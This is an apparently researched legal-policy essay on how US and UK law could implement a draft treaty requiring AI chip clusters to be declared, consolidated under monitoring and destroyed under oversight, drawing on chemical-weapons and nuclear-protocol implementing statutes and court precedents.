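# Drafting National Laws to Carry Out a Treaty on Consolidating and Destroying AI Chips

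## What the treaty would demand and why a domestic law is needed

AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models. The largest models need thousands of them, few companies can make them, and large installations are hard to hide, so some proposals for controlling AI start with the chips. States would agree to find the chips, move them into declared and monitored facilities (a step known as consolidation), and supervise the destruction of any that go out of use. A treaty is an agreement between governments, but private companies own most data centres. Each government would therefore need an implementing statute, a domestic law that turns its treaty promises into legal duties for those owners.

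No such treaty is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), hereafter "the draft agreement", sets out what one might look like, article by article, with commentary. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They call many of their numbers guesses and concede that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist, but the draft agreement is specific enough to test a statute against.

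### Why a treaty does not reach a company

The chip duties are in Article V, which begins "Each Party ensures that within their jurisdiction". A Party is a state that has joined the treaty, so the article places no duties directly on a company that holds chips. If the company refuses to cooperate, only the state is in breach of the treaty.

The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts enforce only some of them directly (lawyers call these self-executing). Others require Congress to act first. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned an International Court of Justice ruling that the United States must review the convictions of certain Mexican nationals. President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's memorandum bound Texas. It read the treaty's wording, that each country "undertakes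 to comply", as a promise of future action by the political branches. The draft agreement's phrase "Each Party ensures" looks like the same kind of promise. If a president ratified the agreement and then ordered a firm to give up its servers, the order would have a weak legal basis unless an existing statute authorized it.

The United States and the United Kingdom would need domestic legislation even if negotiators tried to make the treaty self-executing. On the long-standing view in US law, a treaty cannot by itself create a federal crime or appropriate public money, and a chip programme needs both penalties and a budget. In the United Kingdom, no treaty changes domestic law until Parliament legislates.

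Scher and colleagues assume that states would carry out the treaty through domestic legislation. They cite two US precedents. Congress applied an international weapons ban to private entities through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. They also suggest that the US could take chips by eminent domain, the government's power to acquire private property for public purposes if it pays the owner. Article IX of their treaty requires each state to pass any laws it needs to punish banned research, but Article V has no matching clause for chips.

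An implementing statute fills that gap. It specifies who must file a declaration, a compulsory report of what covered hardware they hold and where. It gives a national authority (the government body that deals with the treaty organisation) the power to demand records, enter buildings and issue orders. It also sets penalties, provides money and specifies which court will hear owners. Its deadlines must be earlier than the treaty's, because a government that must deliver a complete register on day 120 needs time to compile it from the declarations.

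### What Article V requires

The article applies to covered chip clusters, which are groups of AI chips, housed together or networked, with a combined computing capacity or memory of more than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. A Coalition Technical Body would receive the declarations and coordinate monitoring. An Executive Council would sit above it, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto.

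A hypothetical firm has 64 H100s, four times the threshold of 16. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the firm's chips are worth roughly $2 million. The chips fill eight servers in a hall the firm leases, and the firm has pledged them as security for a loan. Although the firm is a small business and clearly not a frontier laboratory, its case raises most of the hard questions about the statute.

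| What the state must do under Article V | Clock | What it means for the 64-chip firm |
|---|---|---|
| Bring every covered cluster into a declared, monitored facility | 120 days from entry into force | The leased hall becomes a declared site, or the chips leave it |
| Submit a register with location, type, quantity, available serial numbers and interconnects | 120 days from entry into force | The firm must identify each chip and the links between servers |
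| Update the register | At least every 90 days | The firm reports again, indefinitely |
| Give notice of transfers and wait for approval | 14 days before the move | The firm cannot sell or shift a server at short notice |
| Allow destruction only under oversight, with a certificate | None | A burnt-out chip counts as a working one until the certificate exists |

The draft agreement does not require governments to own the chips. Large data centres may remain privately owned and stay where they are, under monitoring. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues say that sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually be converted in place, and that clusters below 1,000 must be moved into a manageable number of secure facilities. They give no general rule for clusters in between. The 64-chip firm would therefore probably have to move its chips to a secure facility. It would still own them and would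 use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues do not consider too burdensome because cloud customers already work that way.

The comparison makes the scheme look better than it is, because a cloud customer chose to rent, whereas this firm would have to keep paying for an empty hall after its chips were moved. Those chips are also its lender's collateral, and they would go to a building the lender had never seen. The firm would keep title to its 64 chips but might be unable to switch them on, because Article VII requires chips to be powered off wherever the technical body decides that it cannot verify their use. Compensation law would determine whether the state must then pay.

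Article V gives states 120 days for everything above the threshold, but the appendix has a slower schedule. Monitoring begins on day 1 for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 take until year two. The 64-chip firm is in that last group, so on the drafters' own estimate a state could be in breach over clusters like this one for more than a year and a half. One solution is for a statute to require every owner above the threshold to report at the start, as the appendix already does, but to relocate the hardware in stages. Scher and colleagues also discuss staging in their commentary and note that it allows more time to hide chips.

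A legislator would also have to close some smaller gaps. If a relocation must finish by day 120, notice of it must be submitted by day 106. The notice rule also covers all "AI chips", not just those in covered clusters, so read literally, it requires international approval for the sale of a single accelerator. But Article VI presumes that sales within and between member states will be approved, and another paragraph of Article V requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and aggregation. The statute would have to specify which sales the rule covers. Article V also forbids states to break up clusters to escape the threshold, but the firm itself could legally sell its servers in four lots of 16 chips until a statute made that an offence.

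The draft agreement requires states to give up or destroy AI chips only in limited cases. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping existing chips, which would lengthen the time a rogue state needed to build a dangerous system, but decided that the benefit was not clearly worth the cost. The Executive Council may require a state that has violated the agreement to relinquish AI hardware, and a state that withdraws must remove its covered clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. In either case, the 64-chip firm could lose all its chips because of its government's actions. A statute would therefore need to authorize the destruction of chips, even if nobody expected to use that power.

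These duties do not depend much on who runs the scheme. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another published version of the text, replaces the US-China council with a new international agency and a 15-member board but keeps the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and the 120-day period.

### What an owner can attack, and with what effect

If the firm objects, it can argue in court that the statute is unconstitutional, for instance because Congress has taken property without paying. It can challenge a rule, the detailed regulation an agency writes under the statute, by arguing that the agency went beyond what Congress allowed or skipped a required step such as public comment. It can also challenge the individual order it receives, perhaps because the agency miscounted or gave it no chance to reply. Permits can be challenged too. Scher and colleagues expect that some receiving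 facilities will need extra capacity before they can take in relocated chips, and building it may require local or environmental approval. A neighbour who owns no chips may sue to block that approval, and a successful suit would leave every owner whose chips were due to go there unable to send them.

A lawsuit does not by itself stop the government. Delay comes from what a judge orders along the way or at the end.

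A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops government action while the lawsuit is decided. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it and that an injunction serves the public interest. In that case, the Supreme Court lifted contested limits on naval sonar training, which affected marine mammals, because the public interest in a prepared navy outweighed the harm that the plaintiffs alleged. Government lawyers defending a chip treaty would surely cite the decision. The firm's best ground is irreparable harm, and this argument is much stronger against destruction than against relocation, because the government can return a relocated server to the leased hall but cannot restore a shredded one.

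A stay suspends a decision, such as a rule, an order or a lower court's judgment, while somebody reviews it. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), courts weigh much the same factors for a stay as for an injunction. Stays can shorten delay as well as cause it, because a government under an injunction can ask a higher court for a stay and, if it is granted, carry on in the meantime.

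Vacatur is a court's decision, at the end of a case, to set aside a rule or order so that it no longer binds anyone. The agency then has to start again, possibly with a fresh round of public comment, though judges sometimes leave a defective rule in force while the agency repairs it. Vacatur is dangerous to a programme with deadlines because of its reach. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs before them need, but it left open whether they may still vacate an agency rule for everyone. Vacating the rule that defines covered clusters could therefore release every owner in the country, whereas an injunction for the 64-chip firm would hold up only its 64 chips.

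The acceptable length of a delay depends on what the chips can do in the meantime. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By Scher and colleagues' calculation, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit, so 64 would need around six months. A cluster of 10,000 would need 1.2 days. If the chips keep running unmonitored, a six-month injunction is a tolerable risk for one small firm, less tolerable for many small firms together, and unacceptable for a large data centre.

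### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States and China, which would have to lead a chip treaty, are discussing much smaller steps. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to begin talks reported as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Even these steps may need domestic law, since Paul Triolo, a China and technology analyst, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

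The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Their dispute over chips concerned American limits on what China may buy, not limits under a treaty. Trump does not oppose every safeguard. He had told CBS News that month, "I don't mind guardrails", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

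A bill in Congress shares the draft agreement's purpose but has almost none of its mechanisms. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft agreement's limit, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes a US policy of seeking international agreements. The summary contains no chip register and no duty to move hardware, so the 64-chip firm running existing models in its leased hall would have nothing to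 declare. Assets connected with a violation, which could include chips, could be forfeited, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Both versions were still in committee in November. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress is about to end, since Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even with a more supportive Congress, the bill would still face a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber to override. Ratifying a treaty takes two thirds of the Senate and a president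 willing to sign it.

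## What the chemical and nuclear statutes offer as templates

Two US laws already do part of what a chip statute would have to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 ("the 1998 Act") carries out a treaty that bans chemical weapons. It requires companies to report on plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals and to open those plants to inspectors. The US Additional Protocol Implementation Act ("the 2006 Act"), part of Public Law 109-401, carries out the Additional Protocol, an agreement that extends the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) right to information and access beyond declared nuclear material.

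Drafters could copy much of the text on reporting and inspection from the chemical and nuclear statutes. But neither statute has a procedure for collecting property from its lawful owners, and both took far longer to put into practice than the draft agreement allows.

### What each law contains

| The 1998 Act | Matching part of the 2006 Act | What a chip statute would have to add |
|---|---|---|
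| Title I: makes the State Department the national authority; lets owners claim for property taken | The President picks the agencies by executive order | Power and money to buy, move and store privately owned hardware |
| Title II: makes owning a chemical weapon a crime; provides for forfeiture and loss of export rights | No banned item | Offences suited to a lawful product, such as splitting a cluster to escape the threshold |
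| Title III: notice, consent and warrants for inspections | Similar rules for "complementary access", the Protocol's term for its extra visits | Continuous monitoring as well as occasional visits |
| Title IV: records, reports and confidentiality | Similar rules, with the details left to regulations | A first deadline in the statute itself, updates every 90 days and notice of transfers |
| Title V: fines, court orders and fast hearings for constitutional challenges | Fines and court orders | Orders to move particular chips by a particular date |
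| Title VI: miscellaneous, including bankruptcy | A severability clause, among the general provisions | A clause that starts the owners' duties when the treaty takes effect |

Two of the minor provisions are worth copying. The severability clause in the 2006 Act keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one provision, and the 1998 Act has no equivalent. The bankruptcy clause in the 1998 Act lets regulators and the treaty organisation keep enforcing the rules against a bankrupt company, even though a bankruptcy filing freezes most other claims. This clause would matter if the 64-chip firm failed and its lender tried to keep the servers where they were.

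The main gap concerns ownership. The American government owned the country's stockpile of chemical weapons, and a separate law dealt with destroying it, so the 1998 Act had to provide for only two kinds of holders of chemical weapons. Officials may keep a weapon "pending destruction", and anyone else who knowingly owns one without authority commits a crime and forfeits the weapon on conviction. Ordinary chemical companies must file reports and let inspectors in, but they keep their chemicals and plants.

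This is nearly enough for the largest data centres, because the draft agreement would leave them in place under monitoring, much like a declared chemical plant. The template fails for smaller clusters. The 64-chip firm would have to send servers it lawfully owns to somebody else's building, and neither law covers who orders the move, who pays for it or who is responsible for a server that arrives broken.

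### How long each law took

| Step | Chemical treaty | Months from entry into force | Additional Protocol | Months from entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US signature | January 13, 1993 | 52 before | June 12, 1998 | 127 before |
| Senate consent | April 24, 1997 | 5 days before | March 31, 2004 | 57 before |
| Statute enacted | October 21, 1998 | 18 after | December 18, 2006 | 25 before |
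| Executive order assigning the work | June 25, 1999 | 26 after | February 4, 2008 | 11 before |
| Commerce Department rules | December 30, 1999 | 32 after | October 31, 2008 | 2 before |
| First declarations covering industry | Spring 2000 | about 35 after | Mid-2009 | about 6 after |

The chemical treaty took effect on April 29, 1997, and the Protocol on January 6, 2009. The chemical treaty could not enter into force until at least two years after signature, partly to give states time to pass implementing laws, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The United States had more than four years but still had no statute when the treaty took effect.

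The Senate passed its implementing bill, S. 610, by voice vote on May 23, 1997, less than a month after the treaty took effect. The bill then stalled because of an unrelated dispute over sanctions. The House put the chemical provisions into H.R. 2709, one of three implementing bills that Bowman (2002) lists in a Congressional Research Service brief, and joined them to sanctions on foreign companies that helped Iran build missiles. President Bill Clinton opposed the sanctions and vetoed the whole bill in June 1998. Congress enacted the chemical provisions that October as part of a large spending law.

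The nuclear statute also had to be attached to another bill to pass. A stand-alone bill, the *U.S. Additional Protocol Implementation Act*, did not pass. In July 2006 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported *S. 3709* (2006), which joined the same subject to a bill allowing nuclear exports to India, and the combined package became law that December. A chip statute might also have to be attached to a bill that enough legislators already want, and that bill's opponents would then have reason to vote against both.

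After enactment, a company still could not tell what it had to file until an agency wrote the rules. The 1998 Act told officials to issue the rules "expeditiously" but set no date, and they came out 14 months later (Federal Register, 1999). Under the 2006 Act, the rules took 22 months. More than half of that time passed before the President signed the order that put the law into effect within the executive branch (the order is reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*).

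The draft agreement allows 120 days, or about four months. American chemical companies filed their first declarations about 35 months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, nearly nine times as long, and those declarations did not require anyone to move anything. If Congress had enacted the 1998 Act on the day the convention took effect and everything else had gone at the same pace, the declarations would still have taken 17 months. The rules therefore have to be ready on time as well as the statute.

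Neither programme was an emergency, so these figures don't show how fast the US government can work. The 2006 Act states that the Protocol was "completely voluntary" for the United States, which already had nuclear weapons. A government that feared superintelligence would presumably move faster. But *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the chemical industry had supported its treaty. Chip owners might well oppose a treaty on chips.

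### What the United States could not do in the meantime

The chemical treaty gave states 30 days after entry into force to make their first declarations. The United States submitted its declaration in May 1997 but left out commercial facilities because Congress had not passed the implementing statute, according to the Arms Control Association. Without the statute, the government could still declare its own sites and let inspectors into them. International staff were soon continuously monitoring destruction at Army facilities on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, in Utah and in Nevada.

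Before the 1998 Act, the U.S. government could ask a private company for production figures but could not use the Chemical Weapons Convention to punish a refusal. Officials also could not seek a warrant specific to the treaty if a plant manager turned inspectors away. The Act made such warrants available immediately, but the government still could not enforce reporting until the Commerce Department issued rules that gave companies forms and deadlines.

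The United States was also a poor advocate for compliance while it was breaking the treaty itself. Many other members were breaking it too. The Arms Control Association reported that only 78 of 108 had submitted any declaration at that stage, and nearly half of those were late. Congress's audit office, GAO, was still reporting the problem seven years after the treaty entered into force, in *Delays in Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention Raise Concerns About Proliferation* (2004).

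The same gap would do more harm to a chip treaty. The US government could register the clusters in its national laboratories on time but not those in private data centres, so the register would omit most of what China wanted to know. The 1998 Act, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, is a good one for binding private industry but not for doing so within 120 days.

### The Senate's conditions

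A drafter has to satisfy the Senate as well as the treaty, because senators can attach conditions to their consent. They attached 28 to the chemical treaty. One required the government to obtain a warrant when a company refused an inspection, and another required chemical samples to stay in the United States. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), Senator Pete Domenici said that S. 610 carried out both conditions. Both are now in the 1998 Act.

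Section 307 also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception that Congress added and the treaty does not contain. Joe Biden, then a senator, supported the bill but warned that such a refusal would nearly always violate the treaty, and that China would use the precedent. The Additional Protocol avoids this conflict because American negotiators wrote a national security exclusion into it. Article V of the draft agreement has no such exclusion. If Congress copied section 307 into a chip statute, the President could lawfully refuse inspections that the agreement required, and China would have strong reason to adopt the same clause.

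The Senate's conditions on the Protocol are a better template for timing. Before ratifying, the President had to certify that, within 180 days of ratification, the rules on using the exclusion would be in force and the security assessments of sensitive sites would be complete. The Senate could go further with a chip treaty and forbid ratification until the main rules exist.

### Enacting first, with a trigger clause

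The Protocol's sequence is better for chips. Congress enacted the statute two years before the Protocol took effect, and the Commerce rules were ready two months before. It helped that the United States controlled the date. The Protocol took effect only when Washington told the IAEA that U.S. legal requirements were complete. The chemical treaty, by contrast, took effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, whether or not Congress was ready.

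A statute enacted early needs a trigger clause, which holds back the owners' duties until the treaty takes effect. Both existing laws have a partial version, since a judge can issue a warrant for a routine treaty inspection only if the government shows that the treaty is in force. Congress uses a fuller version in trade law. Its 2011 statute for the free trade agreement with South Korea let officials write regulations immediately but barred those regulations from taking effect before the agreement did. A clause for chips could read:

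> The powers in this Act to appoint staff, spend money and make regulations take effect on enactment. The duties to declare, move or surrender hardware take effect on the day the Agreement enters into force for the United States, which the President shall publish in the Federal Register. Those duties end if the Agreement ends, but not merely because the United States withdraws from it.

Without the last sentence, the government would lose its power over private chips on withdrawal, just when it had to remove or disable them.

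The 64-chip firm could argue that this clause hands Congress's lawmaking power to the President, but it would probably lose. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President suspend duty-free imports once he found that other countries were treating American goods unfairly, whereas under this clause he would only announce a date.

A more serious question is what would give Congress the power to pass the law before the treaty exists. Under *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Congress can rely on a valid treaty to pass laws that might otherwise exceed its powers. An early statute would instead have to rest on Congress's power over interstate commerce, which should easily cover expensive chips that companies buy, lease and rent out across state lines.

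Early rules also bring early lawsuits, which the government should want because the months of litigation can then run before the 120 days begin. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labelling rule before anyone had enforced it, because they faced immediate costs. A judge might accept a similar argument about chips, or might decide that the case is premature because the treaty may never take effect. In that case, the suit would come back during the 120 days.

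The delay between enactment and entry into force gives owners advance warning. The 64-chip firm could split up its cluster or ship it abroad before any duty began. At least the duty to keep sales and location records should therefore start on enactment, so that investigators can later trace where the chips went.

### Why legislators might refuse

Legislators have good reasons not to write a law for a treaty before countries have concluded it. They do not know the final terms, and they would use political effort to impose a burden on American companies that might never serve a purpose. Negotiators might also lose leverage if China could see what Congress had already accepted. The case for waiting is especially strong with the draft agreement, because its numbers are provisional. Negotiators could lower the threshold from 16 chips to 8, and Congress would have to start again.

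Waiting until after ratification has not produced careful legislation. In the 1997 debate on the bill to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, Senator Patrick Leahy said the administration had pressed the Senate to act as quickly as possible after consenting to ratification. The Senate passed the bill ten days after the Judiciary Committee's May 13 hearing, where a Justice Department witness conceded that one section was "inelegant" because it could have punished people for refusing to consent to a search. The committee fixed that section, but Leahy still feared that the compensation scheme might allow "a legal holdup of the U.S. Treasury".

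The objection is to legislating before the text is settled, and signature settles the text. Congress could therefore act between signature and ratification. The United Kingdom did nearly the same in 1998, when Parliament passed a law to carry out the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and left ministers to choose the law's starting date. The treaty itself has still not taken effect.

Under this order, ratification would wait for the rules, which would take 14 to 22 months after enactment at the pace of the two American precedents. Large data centres would keep running unmonitored in the meantime. Congress could shorten the wait by setting a deadline for the rules and by writing the requirement for a first declaration into the statute, since an owner does not need a long regulation to report an address, a chip model and a number of chips.

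## Defining the hardware covered and keeping the definition current

The owner of a room full of servers should be able to tell from the statute alone whether it applies to them. The draft agreement helps by defining a covered chip cluster numerically. But an international official could change those numbers overnight, and US law has no settled way to make such a change binding on private owners.

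### Where the line falls

Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s (989 trillion operations a second) at 16-bit precision. A group of chips is a covered cluster if it exceeds either the computing power of 16 H100-equivalents (15,824 TFLOP/s) or the memory of 16 H100s (1,280 GB).

| Hardware in one building | Computing speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
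| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 15,824 | 1,280 | No, because both figures are exactly on the line |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 23,736 | 1,920 | Yes |
| Two eight-chip H200 servers | 15,824 | 2,256 | Yes, because of memory alone |
| The 64-chip firm's eight servers | 63,296 | 5,120 | Yes |

The H200, a later Nvidia chip, calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so ten of them are enough to exceed the memory limit. Scher and colleagues added this limit to stop developers from training a forbidden model across several small clusters.

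A legislator who copied these definitions would also copy their faults, including a gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents. Article II covers clusters above 16, while Article V exempts chips with a capacity below 16. An owner of two H100 servers could fall into neither group, since each server commonly holds eight chips, and two servers are a natural purchase. The statute should say "more than 16" and "16 or fewer".

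The number 15,824 is both the combined speed of 16 chips in TFLOP/s and the "total processing performance" of a single chip, a measure from US export controls that multiplies speed by precision in bits. A regulation that stated the limit in total processing performance instead of TFLOP/s would set it at one chip instead of 16. The two measures can also give different results for a chip that is unusually fast at low precision, so the statute has to specify which one applies.

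A harder problem is deciding which chips to count together. Under the draft agreement, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a task. Because commercial data centres rent space to many customers, three unrelated companies with one eight-chip server each could form a covered cluster of 24 chips without knowing it. The simplest solution is to require the building's operator to file the declaration and tenants to tell the operator what they have installed.

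### Splitting a cluster

Suppose the 64-chip firm rents halls in four towns and puts two servers in each. Every hall is exactly at the threshold, so the firm has nothing to declare but keeps all its computing power. If the links between the halls are slow enough, the chips become a covered cluster only when the firm runs a job across several halls. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice, because none of the halls would be registered.

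Congress could extend to private owners Article V's bans on splitting clusters and on rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. But a prosecutor would have to prove why the firm moved its servers. Banking law shows how hard this can be. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had paid a casino debt with cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

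A chip statute can avoid most arguments about motive by fixing the status of each chip on a particular date:

> A chip that was part of a covered chip cluster on or after the day the United States signed the Agreement remains covered, wherever it is and whoever holds it, until the national authority releases it in writing. No person may transfer such a chip without giving the recipient written notice of its status.

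The firm's 64 chips would then stay covered in all four towns. The clause uses a past date to identify the chips but punishes only what owners do after it takes effect, so the constitutional ban on retroactive crimes should not be an obstacle. The clause would be hard on a business that closed an office and sold half its servers for ordinary reasons, so the authority needs the power to release chips.

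The clause does not address someone who builds up a new stock, 16 chips at a time, through several companies. To cover that case, the statute would have to count all chips under common control together. A retailer with one server in each of 20 cities would then exceed the limit, even though the treaty does not require the retailer to consolidate anything. Congress could ask such an owner only for a declaration.

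### When the limit changes

The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, may immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the Director-General lowered the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, an owner of two H100 servers who had been outside the treaty would immediately hold twice the limit.

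American procedure is too slow for this. A federal rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, so even a rule published on the day of the change would take effect only as the change expired. Agencies can sometimes skip the wait, but someone still needs the power to adopt the new number. A drafter can provide that power in four main ways.

| Method | Speed | Fair notice to owners | Risk that a US court finds an improper transfer of lawmaking power |
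|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed figures in the statute | Slow, because Congress must pass a new law | Very good | None |
| A reference to the treaty "as amended" | Immediate | Poor unless the government publishes each change | High |
| Agency rules | Days to many months, depending on the procedure | Good after publication | Low if Congress sets limits |
| Changes that take effect unless the legislature objects | Days or weeks | Good after publication | Low if an agency makes the change within limits set by Congress |

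Congress has used both a fixed reference and a changing one in the same statute. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include later "adjustments", which member countries can adopt without a new ratification. But when Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, it tied the schedule to the Protocol "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and barred the agency from going further than the Protocol required. The fixed date gave farmers certainty, but any later tightening needed another law.

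The dangers of a changing reference are clearest in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules. The Protocol let its members exempt "critical uses" of methyl bromide at their meetings. In 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for the following year, including up to 7,659 tons of new production, and called on governments to take existing stocks into account. The EPA approved both amounts in full. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that stocks were large enough to replace new production. It argued that the members' decisions bound the EPA because the Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only if they were consistent with the Protocol.

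The court held that the decisions were not law that a federal court could enforce. It reasoned that if they were, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President and the Senate. The judges avoided that constitutional problem by reading the decisions as political commitments. They compared them to an agreement on a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, reached at a meeting of three countries that had signed a treaty to save fuel. The court thought nobody would say that such an agreement had changed American law.

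An owner of two H100 servers could use this ruling against the Director-General's new limit. The government could reasonably reply that both sides in the methyl bromide case agreed that the decisions were not "adjustments", so the court never decided whether Congress can adopt future adjustments in advance. A chip statute could expressly adopt future changes to the cluster limit, but a court would then have to decide the constitutional question that the D.C. Circuit avoided, probably during the 30-day period.

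Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the holding was limited and that the decisions had filled gaps in the Protocol instead of interpreting it. Given that distinction, an American court might give some weight to guidance from the chip treaty's technical body on what "co-located" means. A new number would be much harder to present as an interpretation of the old one.

Agency rules are safer. In the Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the challengers attacked a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecoms carriers must pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets each quarter, using projections from a private non-profit company. The challengers argued that Congress had given its power to the FCC and that the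 FCC had given its own to the company.

The justices rejected both arguments by six votes to three. They asked whether Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and boundaries for the agency. The law describes the subsidised services as an "evolving level", but the majority considered it enough that the FCC may support only services that are essential, widely used and affordable. The majority also upheld the company's role because the FCC can revise the company's figures and has 14 days to make further changes before the rate counts as approved.

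Congress could therefore let the national authority adjust the cluster limit as technology improves, if the statute specified the purpose and the range. It could also let the authority start from the technical body's figure. But the FCC appoints the private company's directors and approves its budget, while no American agency would control the technical body, so the authority would need to make its own decision and be free to reject the figure. Rejecting it might put the United States in breach of the treaty, but Washington could avoid that by using its veto on the Executive Council to cancel the change.

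A challenge to this arrangement would probably fail. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power only twice, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. But the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, suggests that the Court has found other ways to restrain agencies, including the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. A statute that merely let the authority "define AI chips" would be a weak basis for a rule covering thousands of new owners.

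The fourth method works better in Britain than in the United States. British ministers can often make regulations that stay in force unless either House of Parliament annuls them within 40 days, so a new limit could apply at once. In the United States, *INS v. Chadha* (1983) prevents one chamber of Congress from cancelling an executive decision by itself. Congress has to pass a law, which the President can veto. Congress can already cancel ordinary agency rules this way, so a special procedure for chips would add little except a waiting period.

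### Fair notice when a crime depends on the number

An owner who breaks the chip rules might face prosecution, so the statute also has to give fair warning. *Lambert v. California* (1957) concerned a Los Angeles rule that made it a crime for anyone with a serious criminal record to stay in the city without registering. The Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction because nothing showed that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty. If the limit were lowered to cover two H100 servers, their owner would have a similar defence the next day, because he would have done nothing new and the change might have appeared only on an international body's website. Publication in the Federal Register counts as legal notice to the public, but it would be unfair to prosecute him before he had time to read it.

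Drug law offers a model for urgent changes. Congress lets the Attorney General ban a new drug temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, after publishing a notice and waiting 30 days. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power, even though it let an official decide what would be a crime. The chip version would have to work faster, which is easier to justify if the owner's first duty is only to leave the chips where they are:

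> The national authority may, by order published in the Federal Register, adopt a lower limit set by the Coalition Technical Body, but not below 8 H100-equivalents or 640 GB of memory. The order lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council has approved the change. An owner covered by the Act only because of the order must not knowingly move or sell the chips, and must declare them within 14 days of publication.

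Even this would leave the United States in breach until the authority published the order. Negotiators could solve this by giving states a few days to carry out each change.

### What the chemical definition shows about scope

The 1998 Act defines the chemicals it covers in two ways. For the crime of possessing or using a chemical weapon, the U.S. Congress covered any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless the person has a permitted purpose such as industry or research. For inspections and reporting, it used the lists of chemicals, called schedules, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex.

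The difference mattered in November 2019, when the treaty's members added the Novichok group of nerve agents to the schedules, with effect from June 2020. American criminal law already covered these poisons when someone intended them as weapons, so Congress did not need to amend it. But companies' reporting duties depended on the Commerce Department, whose regulations contain their own copy of the schedules. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later amended its regulations by final rule to lower the concentration at which companies must declare mixtures containing certain listed chemicals.

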